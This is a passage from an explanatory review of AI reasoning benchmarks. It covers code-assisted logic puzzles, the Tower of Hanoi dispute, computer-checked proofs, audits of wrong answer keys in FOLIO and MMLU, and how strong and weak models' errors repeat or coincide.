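The ranking is less certain, because the two models with the highest scores also wrote the translations behind the answer key. If both misread an ambiguous rule in the same way and the expert didn't notice, their answers based on that misreading would be marked correct. This could have added to their lead of at least 16 points over the other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was both tested and used to judge whether each answer matched the key, but comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than solving the problem.

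### What changes when models can write code?

The Hard items have so many possible arrangements that checking them all by hand is impractical. One asks for a count whose correct answer is 55,002. The researchers tested models on these items without tools, with a computer for writing and running programs, and with the same computer plus the modelling library used to create the answer key.

| Model | No tools (%) | With code (%) | With code and library (%) |
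|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |

Claude Opus 5's score rose by 40 points when it could write code. So on many problems, it understood the rules well enough to turn them into a correct program but couldn't search through the possible arrangements without one. Most models wrote ordinary Python programs that went through the arrangements and discarded those that broke a rule.

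A program doesn't help if the model translates the rules incorrectly. On the problem with 55,002 arrangements, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a correct program when it had only the basic tools. With the library, it applied a rule about frozen funds under the wrong condition and got 63,092. The library raised the scores of five models and lowered those of two.

The hardest questions asked for a minimal set of contradictory rules, meaning that removing any one rule ends the contradiction. The four conditions about Carol, Bob and Alice in the SATBench example form such a set. Models with code got only 15.3% of these questions right, whether or not they had the library.

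The low scores without tools don't show that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *HyperLogic* reports no human scores, but a person who understood every rule would also struggle to count 55,002 arrangements without a computer.

### An earlier dispute about long puzzles

In 2025, researchers argued about whether similar failures showed a limit on models' reasoning or only on their ability to carry out long procedures. Farajtabar and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and giving them the solution method made little difference.

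Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could write. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk puzzle requires roughly 82,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles with a three-person boat also had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives a condition under which that boat can take at most five pairs of people across, but the original study included larger groups and counted the models as failing on them.

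Farajtabar and colleagues later removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, but the main result didn't depend on them. An eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, and the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves. Running out of space or stopping early would leave a solution unfinished but wouldn't cause an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested puzzles of up to eight disks and found no answers cut short.

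Lawsen also asked models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. But the trial was small, and the puzzle is so well known that the models could have recalled the program. HyperLogic's problems were new, so its results with code are better evidence that models can understand a problem they can't work through by hand.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and still found that accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew. They argue that accuracy should fall gradually in a model that reasons and suddenly in one that matches patterns.

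However, a small, constant error rate per move can also produce a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the solution, it will solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time and nine disks (511 moves) less than 1% of the time.

Accumulated errors are a weaker explanation for the failures on river crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Farajtabar and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of larger river crossings in training. This contrast is some of their best evidence that the models relied on familiar solutions, although each move in a river crossing also involves more choices.

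Utsho and colleagues tested models older than GPT-5.5, the first model that Bubeck said was free of the problem, so their results don't contradict him. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.7% on the Hard items, so newer models still have limits without tools, though on much larger problems.

### Proofs checked by computer

Open problems in mathematics have no answer options and no known solutions to recall. In 2026, AI models solved many of them, often with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check that every step follows logically from the previous ones.

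In November, OpenAI published one such proof about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result concerns circuits built from gates, each of which forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The standard method, published in 1965, uses about *N* log *N* gates for *N* samples. OpenAI proved that the smallest possible number lies between two bounds:

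*c* × *N* × (log *N*)<sup>1/2</sup> ≤ number of gates ≤ *C* × *N* × (log *N*)<sup>1/2 + ε</sup>

Here ε can be any positive number, *c* is a positive constant, and *C* is a constant that may depend on ε. At a million samples, the standard method's log *N* factor is roughly 20 and the new factor is roughly 4.5, so the saving is at most four- to fivefold before counting the constants.

Describing one circuit that works proves the upper bound. The lower bound is a claim about every possible circuit, so no one could prove it by trying candidates until one worked. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the Lean proof and confirmed that it had no gaps or added assumptions. The checker also correctly rejected an altered version of the theorem with 1/3 in place of 1/2.

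In another proof released that day, OpenAI showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup>, where ω is exactly 9/4. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω was 2. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer. Aaronson had also expected that proving ω to be greater than 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

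### What the proofs show about benchmark scores

The proofs show that at least some AI models can produce long, valid arguments for conclusions that nobody had reached before. Neither matching answers to options nor luck can explain this. Luck can help a model get a perfect score on a 77-item exam, but it won't produce a long, valid proof.

Published proofs alone don't show how often models succeed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release in which OpenAI gave results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems had been tried to get the ten solutions it published around the start of August. A low success rate on problems that mathematicians hadn't solved doesn't count against a model's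 reasoning, but it means the proofs can't be compared directly with a benchmark score.

The October results also vary in how well they have been checked. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a model might find by proposing candidates and checking them. Most of the rest were general proofs, which are harder to explain that way.

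A valid proof doesn't show how the model found it, and OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. The model may have combined familiar steps, as Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" would suggest, and tried many combinations before one worked. But mathematicians also build proofs from familiar steps, and the conclusion of the finished proof does follow from its premises.

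The October results came from an unreleased model that used roughly three hours of computing per result. Its success is weak evidence of how a different model answered an LSAT item in a few minutes or less. The tasks also differ, because Lean checks a proof of a precisely stated theorem, whereas the bus question requires judgment about what an informal argument assumes. Even a model that can prove new theorems may use a shortcut on a multiple-choice question if the options allow one.

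## How reliable are the answer keys?

A benchmark marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from the key, even if the key is wrong. Wrong keys lower the score of a model that reasons well and can raise the score of one that has memorized the keys or learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with the options True, False and Unknown, and eight of the keys are wrong. Someone who reasons perfectly will score 92%. Another test-taker has studied many questions by the same writers and tends to make the same mistakes. If this person gets 87 of the other 92 questions right and agrees with six of the eight wrong keys, they will score 93%, higher than the perfect reasoner. A model that had memorized every key would score 100%.

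Wrong keys can also make models look more alike than they are. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model truly answers correctly. Assume that the model is equally accurate on questions with right and wrong keys, and that its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options. On a question with a wrong key, it gets the point only by making the same mistake as the key, so:

measured accuracy = 0.92*a* + 0.08 × (1 − *a*)/2 = 0.04 + 0.88*a*

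A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 83.2%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 8.8 points.

### The FOLIO audit

In FOLIO, both the logical formulas and the True, False or Unknown labels can be wrong. Only wrong labels affect a model's score on the usual test, because the model reads the English text and the tester compares its answer with the label.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set, which are 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. They found faulty formulas in 117 entries (42.5%). Of these, 29 had errors of form, such as a missing bracket or a misspelled symbol, and the other 88 misstated the meaning. A set of premises, which averages about six sentences, counted as faulty if the formula for any of its sentences was wrong. The researchers estimate that about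 82% of individual sentences have correct formulas.

One faulty entry is about a club whose inactive members all chaperone high school dances. No club member who chaperones the dances is a student at the school, so the inactive members can't be students there. But one formula used the symbol "highSchoolDance" and another used "highSchoolDances". A solver program treats these as unrelated, so it can't make the inference. Another formula misspelled the name of a member, Bonnie, so the solver treats her as two people. FOLIO still had the correct label, Unknown, for the conclusion that Bonnie often performs in talent shows, because the premises don't settle whether she does.

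FOLIO's labels were much more reliable than its formulas. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of the 202 labels, or 8.4%. They also ran a solver on the original formulas, and its answer differed from FOLIO's label 18% of the time, mostly because of faulty formulas.

The faulty formulas had a large effect on a different test, in which models translate English into logic. A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula. With corrected references, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o mini, and from 47.5% to 58.5% for Qwen3 30B. The errors had hidden most of Gemma's lead over GPT-4o mini, which grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. The researchers also corrected the list of symbols they gave the models, which may explain part of the improvement.

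Changing 17 of 202 labels can raise or lower a score on FOLIO's True, False or Unknown questions by at most 8.4 points. These gains of 11 to 23 points therefore don't show how much correct labels would raise scores on those questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.0% on FOLIO. If 8.4% of the labels used to score it were also wrong, and the assumptions behind the formula above hold, its true accuracy would be about 92%. Wrong labels would then explain about half of the 15 points it lost. This estimate is rough because the audit covered only 202 labels, so the error rate in the rest of FOLIO could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

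### Can repairing the formulas reveal a wrong label?

*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, March 2026) described a cleaned version of FOLIO. A theorem prover worked out which label followed from the original formulas. If that label differed from FOLIO's, one language model looked for mistakes in the formulas and another corrected them. The process repeated until the formulas gave FOLIO's label or it reached a limit on attempts.

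This process can repair formulas, but it can't reliably find wrong labels, because it uses the existing label as its target. If the formulas are right and the label is wrong, the process must either introduce an error into the formulas or fail. If the formulas and the label share the same mistake, they pass immediately. Even two separate translations can give the same answer when both contain errors. In the audit behind *HyperLogic*, both translations needed corrections for 27.0% of the questions on which they initially gave the same answer.

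Of the 203 validation questions in the cleaned set, 154 passed directly, 10 passed after repair and 39 remained unresolved. Ni and colleagues identified possible label errors in 1.5% of the questions, or about three, while Brunello and colleagues corrected 17. This difference is consistent with the process having missed most wrong labels, but the two teams may also have applied different standards.

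Ni and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 203 questions, including the 39 unresolved ones. It scored 73.9% with a chain of thought and 86.7% when it translated each problem into a program for a solver. The repairs to the formulas can't have affected either score, since the model worked from the English text. Both methods were graded against the same labels, so wrong labels don't explain the gap between them. On the 61 questions labelled False, the model got 27 right with a chain of thought and 47 with the solver.

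### Audits of other logic tests

Problems that a program generates tend to have more reliable keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised parts of 15 benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, in which every question should be clear and every key correct. They included 200 questions from each of three logic tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The tasks involve counting objects, working out an order from clues and following directions. Two had no bad questions, and the other had nine. The researchers say there were so few because software generated the tasks.

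Bad questions accounted for 24% of the models' errors on the third task and none of their errors on the other two. So most of the mistakes on these tasks were the models' own, and it isn't safe to assume that a strong model's last few errors come from faults in the answer key.

These counts are minimums because Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one of several leading models disagreed with its key. They would have missed a wrong key that every model agreed with, or an ambiguous question that every model read the way its writer did.

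Keys that people wrote or copied are less reliable. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts found faults in 13 of the Formal Logic questions and 26 of the Logical Fallacies questions. Of the 13 faulty Formal Logic questions, only one had a wrong key. Nine had more than one correct option, so a sound reasoner could only guess between them. In one, for example, (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* was keyed as correct and *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* as wrong, although both mean "*F* and *L* and not *C*".

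The experts agreed almost perfectly about which Formal Logic questions were faulty (a Cohen's kappa of 1.0, where 0 is chance agreement) but agreed less about the Logical Fallacies questions (0.71). This suggests that answer keys are harder to audit when the arguments are informal, as they are in most ReClor and LSAT questions.

ReClor's keys have the advantage of coming from exams that experts wrote, as Yu and colleagues point out. LogiQA's makers revised their benchmark as LogiQA 2.0, which *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024) describes as updated and reannotated. Neither fact establishes how many of the answers are wrong. Adapting exam questions can also create new errors, as it did with the LogiHard question about smoking.

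### Models that agree with wrong keys

Models' answers can help auditors find wrong keys without reading every question. On a sound question, stronger models should be more likely to match the key. If the key is wrong, they should be less likely to. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. None of the seven benchmarks was a logic exam. For each question, they fitted the curve:

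chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is a model's overall ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the chance of matching the key changes with ability. The weakest models match the key with probability *c* and the strongest with probability *d*. Land and Bikel fitted each curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flagged the question if the curve with *d* = 0 fitted better.

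GPT-5.4 marked the keys as wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those it classed as subjective. Because GPT-5.4 is a strong model, its verdicts aren't independent of the pattern the method looks for. A wrong option that strong models tend to choose would produce the same pattern, so a person still has to check each flagged question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also used statistics on models' answers to guide expert review, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

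Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, one of the models that Land and Bikel tested, may have benefited from wrong answer keys. It is a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and the flagged questions involved picking the best of several answers. Its choices matched the suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. They couldn't check because the developers haven't released the training data.

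Gema and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same problem. Models did about as well on MMLU's faulty Formal Logic questions as on the sound ones, or better, which the researchers saw as possible evidence of memorization. But only 13 questions were faulty, and most of those had several correct options, including the one in the key, so a model could have chosen it by reasoning.

### When the right answer depends on the reading

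Some keys are open to dispute because the question has more than one reasonable reading. Brunello and colleagues marked 49 of FOLIO's 275 validation entries as ambiguous, including one about a club whose members either perform often in talent shows or are inactive. The conclusion that no frequent performer is inactive is True if "either … or" rules out both, and Unknown if it allows both.

The word "follows" can be ambiguous too. An example is the argument "You must tell the truth, therefore you must tell the truth or lie." In the standard logic of obligation, "you must do something" means that you do it in every acceptable course of action. If you tell the truth in all of them, you also tell the truth or lie in all of them, so the inference is valid. In conversation, though, "you must tell the truth or lie" suggests that lying is acceptable, so most people would presumably reject the inference.

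*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* compared four reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 200 such inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns. The non-reasoning models used a chain of thought. The prompt asked whether one statement follows from another, without specifying a standard. The table shows how often the models gave the everyday answer on the six patterns where it conflicts with formal logic.

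| Example of the pattern | Valid in standard logic | Acceptable in everyday use | Reasoning models (%) | Non-reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Yes | No | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside | Yes | No | 1.3 | 40.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | No | Yes | 36.3 | 80.0 |
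| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | No | Yes | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | No | Yes | 16.3 | 38.3 |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | No | Yes | 2.5 | 41.7 |

The reasoning models were right every time on the other four patterns, where the two standards agree, so their low figures in the table don't reflect a general weakness at logic. On the 120 items where the standards conflict, GPT-OSS 120B's answers would score 83.9% with a formal key and 8.9% with an everyday one.

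The models' answers changed considerably when the prompt said which standard to use. When it asked for strict formal logic, the reasoning models gave the formal answer on 92% to 99% of the conflicting items. Two of the three non-reasoning models also did so on more than 90%, so they could apply formal rules even though they had given everyday answers to the original prompt. When the prompt asked for everyday intuition, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer on only 49% to 76%.

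That last result is the best evidence of a real limitation, because this time the prompt specified which standard to apply. But the everyday labels come from the literature on logic and language, and the researchers haven't checked them against the judgments of many ordinary people. For example, someone could reasonably deny that permission to take the train implies permission not to take it.

The researchers suggest that reasoning models tend to give formal-logic answers because they were trained on formal tasks. Comparisons within two pairs of models support this, since the models in each pair share a base model but differ in later training. On inferences that are valid but sound wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time and the non-reasoning version 66.7%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%. Writing out steps doesn't by itself cause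 the tendency. On the truth-or-lie pattern, non-reasoning models gave the everyday answer 50.0% of the time with a chain of thought and 3.3% without one.

A model trained on many questions with answer keys that follow formal logic may learn to reason formally, and it may also learn that test writers usually want the formal reading. Both would raise its score on a test that doesn't state which standard applies. Stating the standard in the prompt would remove the second advantage.

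## How do strong models' errors differ from weak models' errors?

A wrong answer on a logic test can come from a slip in otherwise sound reasoning, a cue that made a wrong option attractive, or a mistake in the answer key. Researchers can begin to tell these apart by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether different models choose the same wrong option.

### Asking the same LSAT items again

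Ku scored models on 1,037 older LSAT items, then shuffled the options and counted the items on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In a separate run, each model answered every item five times, and Ku compared the first answer with the majority vote. The last four columns of the table give item counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right/wrong changed after shuffling (%) | All five answers agree (%) | First answer wrong | Corrected by the vote | Still wrong | Right answers lost in the vote |
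|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5 | 92.8 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 | 93.7 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.1 | 91.7 | 30 | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4 | 94.9 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.1 | 92.8 | 29 | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.2 | 88.9 | 57 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 29.7 | 35.3 | 428 | 98 | 330 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 25.0 | 44.6 | 374 | 99 | 275 | 48 |

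Shuffling the answer options changed the result on at most 6.2% of items for the six larger models, but on 25% to 30% for the two small ones. The small models' total scores barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. For the 7B model, 150 items went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened even if the model had answered again with the options in their original order.

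The share of items on which all five answers agree, called unanimity, depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model had the same chance *p* of answering every item correctly, and its five answers were independent. Five matching wrong answers would be very rare, so:

unanimity ≈ *p*<sup>5</sup>

The 7B model got 58.7% of its first answers right. If it had the same chance of being right on every item, its unanimity would be about 7%. The actual figure was 35%, so it must have answered some items much more reliably than others. The same calculation for GPT-5, which had 97.3% accuracy, gives 87%, compared with an actual figure of 93%. Most of the difference in unanimity between the two models therefore follows from the difference in their accuracy, and is weak evidence of whether they repeat their mistakes.

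### Do strong models repeat their mistakes?

Ku concludes that strong models' errors do differ from weak models' errors. According to Ku, a strong model that misses an item typically chooses the same wrong option all five times, so voting can't correct the error.

The vote counts don't support this as a general rule. Some errors are slips, where a model misses an item it usually gets right, and others are persistent, where its most common answer is wrong. The vote corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 first-answer errors, so the model can have given the same wrong answer all five times on at most ten of those items. For the six larger models together, the vote corrected 79 of 199 errors, or 40%, ranging from 19% for QwQ-32B to 64% for GPT-5.

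Slips made up a smaller share of the two small models' errors. The vote corrected 197 of their 802 first-answer errors, or 25%, and turned 106 right answers into wrong ones. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one, and for these models it often wasn't. On nine items of the April 2025 test, the 7B model was right in only one or two of its five attempts, so its persistent errors include some on items it can sometimes solve.

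The larger models also made slips on the April 2025 test, where the vote corrected five of their 17 first-answer errors. Kimi K2 Thinking had a perfect score in the main run but missed two items with its first answer in this one, and the vote corrected one of them.

GPT-5's 18 slips may overstate how often its reasoning fails. In the main run it missed only 12 of the same 1,037 items, and shuffling changed the result on five. In the five-answer run it missed 28 with its first answer, and its five answers disagreed on about 75 items. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but a different setting or some unreadable answers might. The vote mostly brought GPT-5 back to its earlier level, scoring 99.0%, while a single answer in the main run scored 98.8%.

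After the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 repeated ten of its original 12 errors. Together, the six larger models repeated 103 of 172 errors (60%), and the two small ones repeated 544 of 831 (65%). But if errors fell on items at random, the 7B model would repeat about 43% of its errors because it misses 43% of items, while GPT-5 would repeat about 1%. The strong models' errors are therefore concentrated on a few items. Ku is right that strong models have a core of persistent errors, but many of their other errors are slips.

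Weaker models also make persistent errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that their wrong answers followed non-random patterns that were correlated across models.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Five answers are too few to classify an item reliably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used at least 30 per question and split each model's error into two parts:

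error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to choose a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model chooses the key 60% of the time and one distractor 40% of the time. The error on each attempt is the sum of the squared differences between the model's choice and the key, counting 1 for a chosen option and 0 for the others. A wrong choice has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The model's average answer is 0.6 for the key and 0.4 for the distractor, which gives a squared bias of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48, or 60% of the error, is variance. A model that always chose the distractor would have no variance. The main results use a different measure of distance, but the squared version gave the same pattern.

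Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on MMLU and GPQA. The models' errors were less consistent on questions that took longer reasoning. When they split the attempts at each GPQA question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were also noticeably less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

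These results count against the idea that errors simply become more deterministic as models improve. They are also what we would expect if long chains of thought give a model more chances to make mistakes. But neither benchmark is a logic exam, and each attempt included a different set of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance may come from those examples rather than from random lapses.

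### Items that every model misses

LogiEval, a 2025 collection of exam questions by Liu and colleagues, can be used to compare models across question formats. Its harder subset, LogiEval-Hard, contains the 1,617 items that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed in at least two of three attempts. The table shows the range of scores for the seven reasoning models on the full collection, and the score of one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on the hard items. It leaves out two formats with ten or fewer hard items.

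| Format | Seven models, all items (%) | Gemini 2.0, all items (%) | Gemini 2.0, hard items (%) | Number of hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition matching | 87.4–96.1 | 91.2 | 42.9 | 28 |
| Logical sequence | 83.5–95.2 | 91.5 | 61.9 | 21 |
| Argument analysis | 81.2–89.9 | 87.0 | 65.4 | 263 |
| Textual entailment (does a conclusion follow?) | 75.2–83.8 | 75.2 | 28.0 | 982 |
| Situational judgement | 67.6–77.3 | 74.3 | 61.4 | 70 |
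| Blood relations (working out family ties) | 58.2–74.9 | 73.8 | 22.7 | 22 |
| Artificial language (decoding invented words) | 54.5–91.7 | 80.9 | 60.0 | 120 |
| Syllogism | 51.9–73.5 | 70.2 | 16.0 | 100 |

No model was best in every category. Grok 3 scored highest on artificial language and lowest on syllogisms. Differences in training on particular formats might explain such uneven profiles, which would not appear if the models differed only in a single general ability to reason.

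Liu and colleagues report that all seven models missed 18.3% of the items, but the models' scores on each format rule this out. Any item that all seven missed must be among the best model's errors. On argument analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini missed only 10.1% of the items, so all seven models can have missed at most that share. The same calculation for each format gives a maximum of about 14.5% for the whole collection. The true share could be much lower. Even a few percent would be far more than chance predicts, because seven models that each missed a random fifth of the items would all miss the same one only about once in 78,000 items.

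The paper also states that Gemini missed 82.3% of the items the small model missed, but Gemini got 37.97% of those items right, so it missed about 62%. The comparison may be reversed, because the small model missed roughly four-fifths of the items Gemini missed on the full collection.

The entailment items suggest two possible explanations for the overlap. Most items in the hard subset have three options, so guessing would get 33% right. Gemini got 28% of the 982 entailment items right, too far below a third to be bad luck. Both models may favor the same wrong answers, or the answer key may be wrong or open to dispute.

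Selecting items that a model fails also selects items with wrong answer keys. In the FOLIO audit, 8.4% of labels needed correction. If LogiEval had the same error rate and the small model failed every item with a wrong key, those items would make up about a third of the hard subset. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published an audit of LogiEval's keys. But entailment items are prone to disputes. The annotators' instructions listed the options "valid", "invalid" and "uncertain", and used the step from "All birds fly" to "Penguins fly" as an example of an invalid inference. A reader who assumes that penguins are birds would call it valid, while one who doesn't could reasonably answer "uncertain".

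Liu and colleagues also argue that models find different items hard than people do. All seven models missed an item that 63% of people got right, while six of the seven solved one that only 18% of people got right. If this were typical, it would be important, because a person who solves the hardest problems can usually solve the moderately hard ones. But the table behind the argument has five rows, each with seven answers, apparently one from each model to a single item. Five items are enough to show that such reversals happen but too few to show how common they are. The statistical tests also treat the answers as independent trials, although models tend to fail on the same items.

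### Missed cases and misread rules

HyperLogic's problems are not multiple-choice, so a wrong answer shows more about what went wrong than a wrong letter would. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the errors on the Base items into nine types. The table gives the three main types as a share of each model's errors. The last column is the error rate on questions whose answers are long lists or large counts, divided by the rate on questions whose answers are short lists or small counts.

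| Model | Missed valid cases (%) | Included invalid cases (%) | Misread a rule or condition (%) | Error rate, large answers ÷ small answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.6 | 27.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 11.8 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.7 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.6 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4 | 18.4 | 15.0 | About 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.4 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 2.3 |
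| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

Without its last clue, the three-house puzzle has two possible photographers, so an answer that names only one misses a valid case. Six of the seven models missed valid cases at least twice as often as they included cases that the rules exclude. GPT-5.6 Sol made both kinds of mistake about equally often.

The two best models usually got only one sub-question wrong on the items they failed. *HyperLogic* reports that this was true of 70% of the items GPT-5.6 Sol failed and 56% of those Claude Opus 5 failed. These models therefore generally understood the situation well enough to answer most sub-questions. They also did better on questions with large answers than on those with small ones, whereas four of the other five models did worse. This suggests that being unable to track many cases explains less of the leaders' remaining errors than of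 the weaker models' errors.

For one of the models, the length of the reasoning supports the same conclusion. On the hardest third of the items, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of about 73,000 tokens when it answered correctly and 9,500 when it didn't, so it may often have failed because it stopped too soon. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro showed the reverse, with medians of about 12,000 tokens for correct answers and 26,000 for incorrect ones, perhaps because it wrote more when it was stuck.

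These patterns resemble incomplete or careless inference more than reliance on surface cues. But a model gave each error a single label, and *HyperLogic* doesn't report how often people agreed with those labels. A model that had learned a routine for listing cases and applied it imperfectly would also miss some cases.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If models share shortcuts, they should choose the same wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. For 71 models answering four-option questions from MMLU, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

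When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a company or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither. Based on the researchers' regression for MMLU, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed.

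Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They grouped models of similar accuracy from different developers and measured how similar their mistakes were, adjusting for accuracy. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they judged that difficulty didn't explain the trend.

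Later work also found heavy overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote fell short partly because the models shared errors and partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that using models from several companies may provide less variety than it seems to.

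None of this proves that the models share a shortcut. Random choice among distractors is too low a baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In the bus question, two people who reason separately and make a mistake may both choose A, the most tempting distractor. If one of three distractors attracted three-quarters of the errors on every question, two independent models would choose the same wrong answer on about 59% of the questions they both missed (0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 0.59). That is almost exactly the figure for MMLU.

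Wrong answer keys would also make accurate models look more alike. Two models that reasoned perfectly would lose points only on questions where the key is wrong, and both would choose the correct option there, so they would agree on all of their "errors". As models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of the ones they miss, which could explain some of the rise in agreement.

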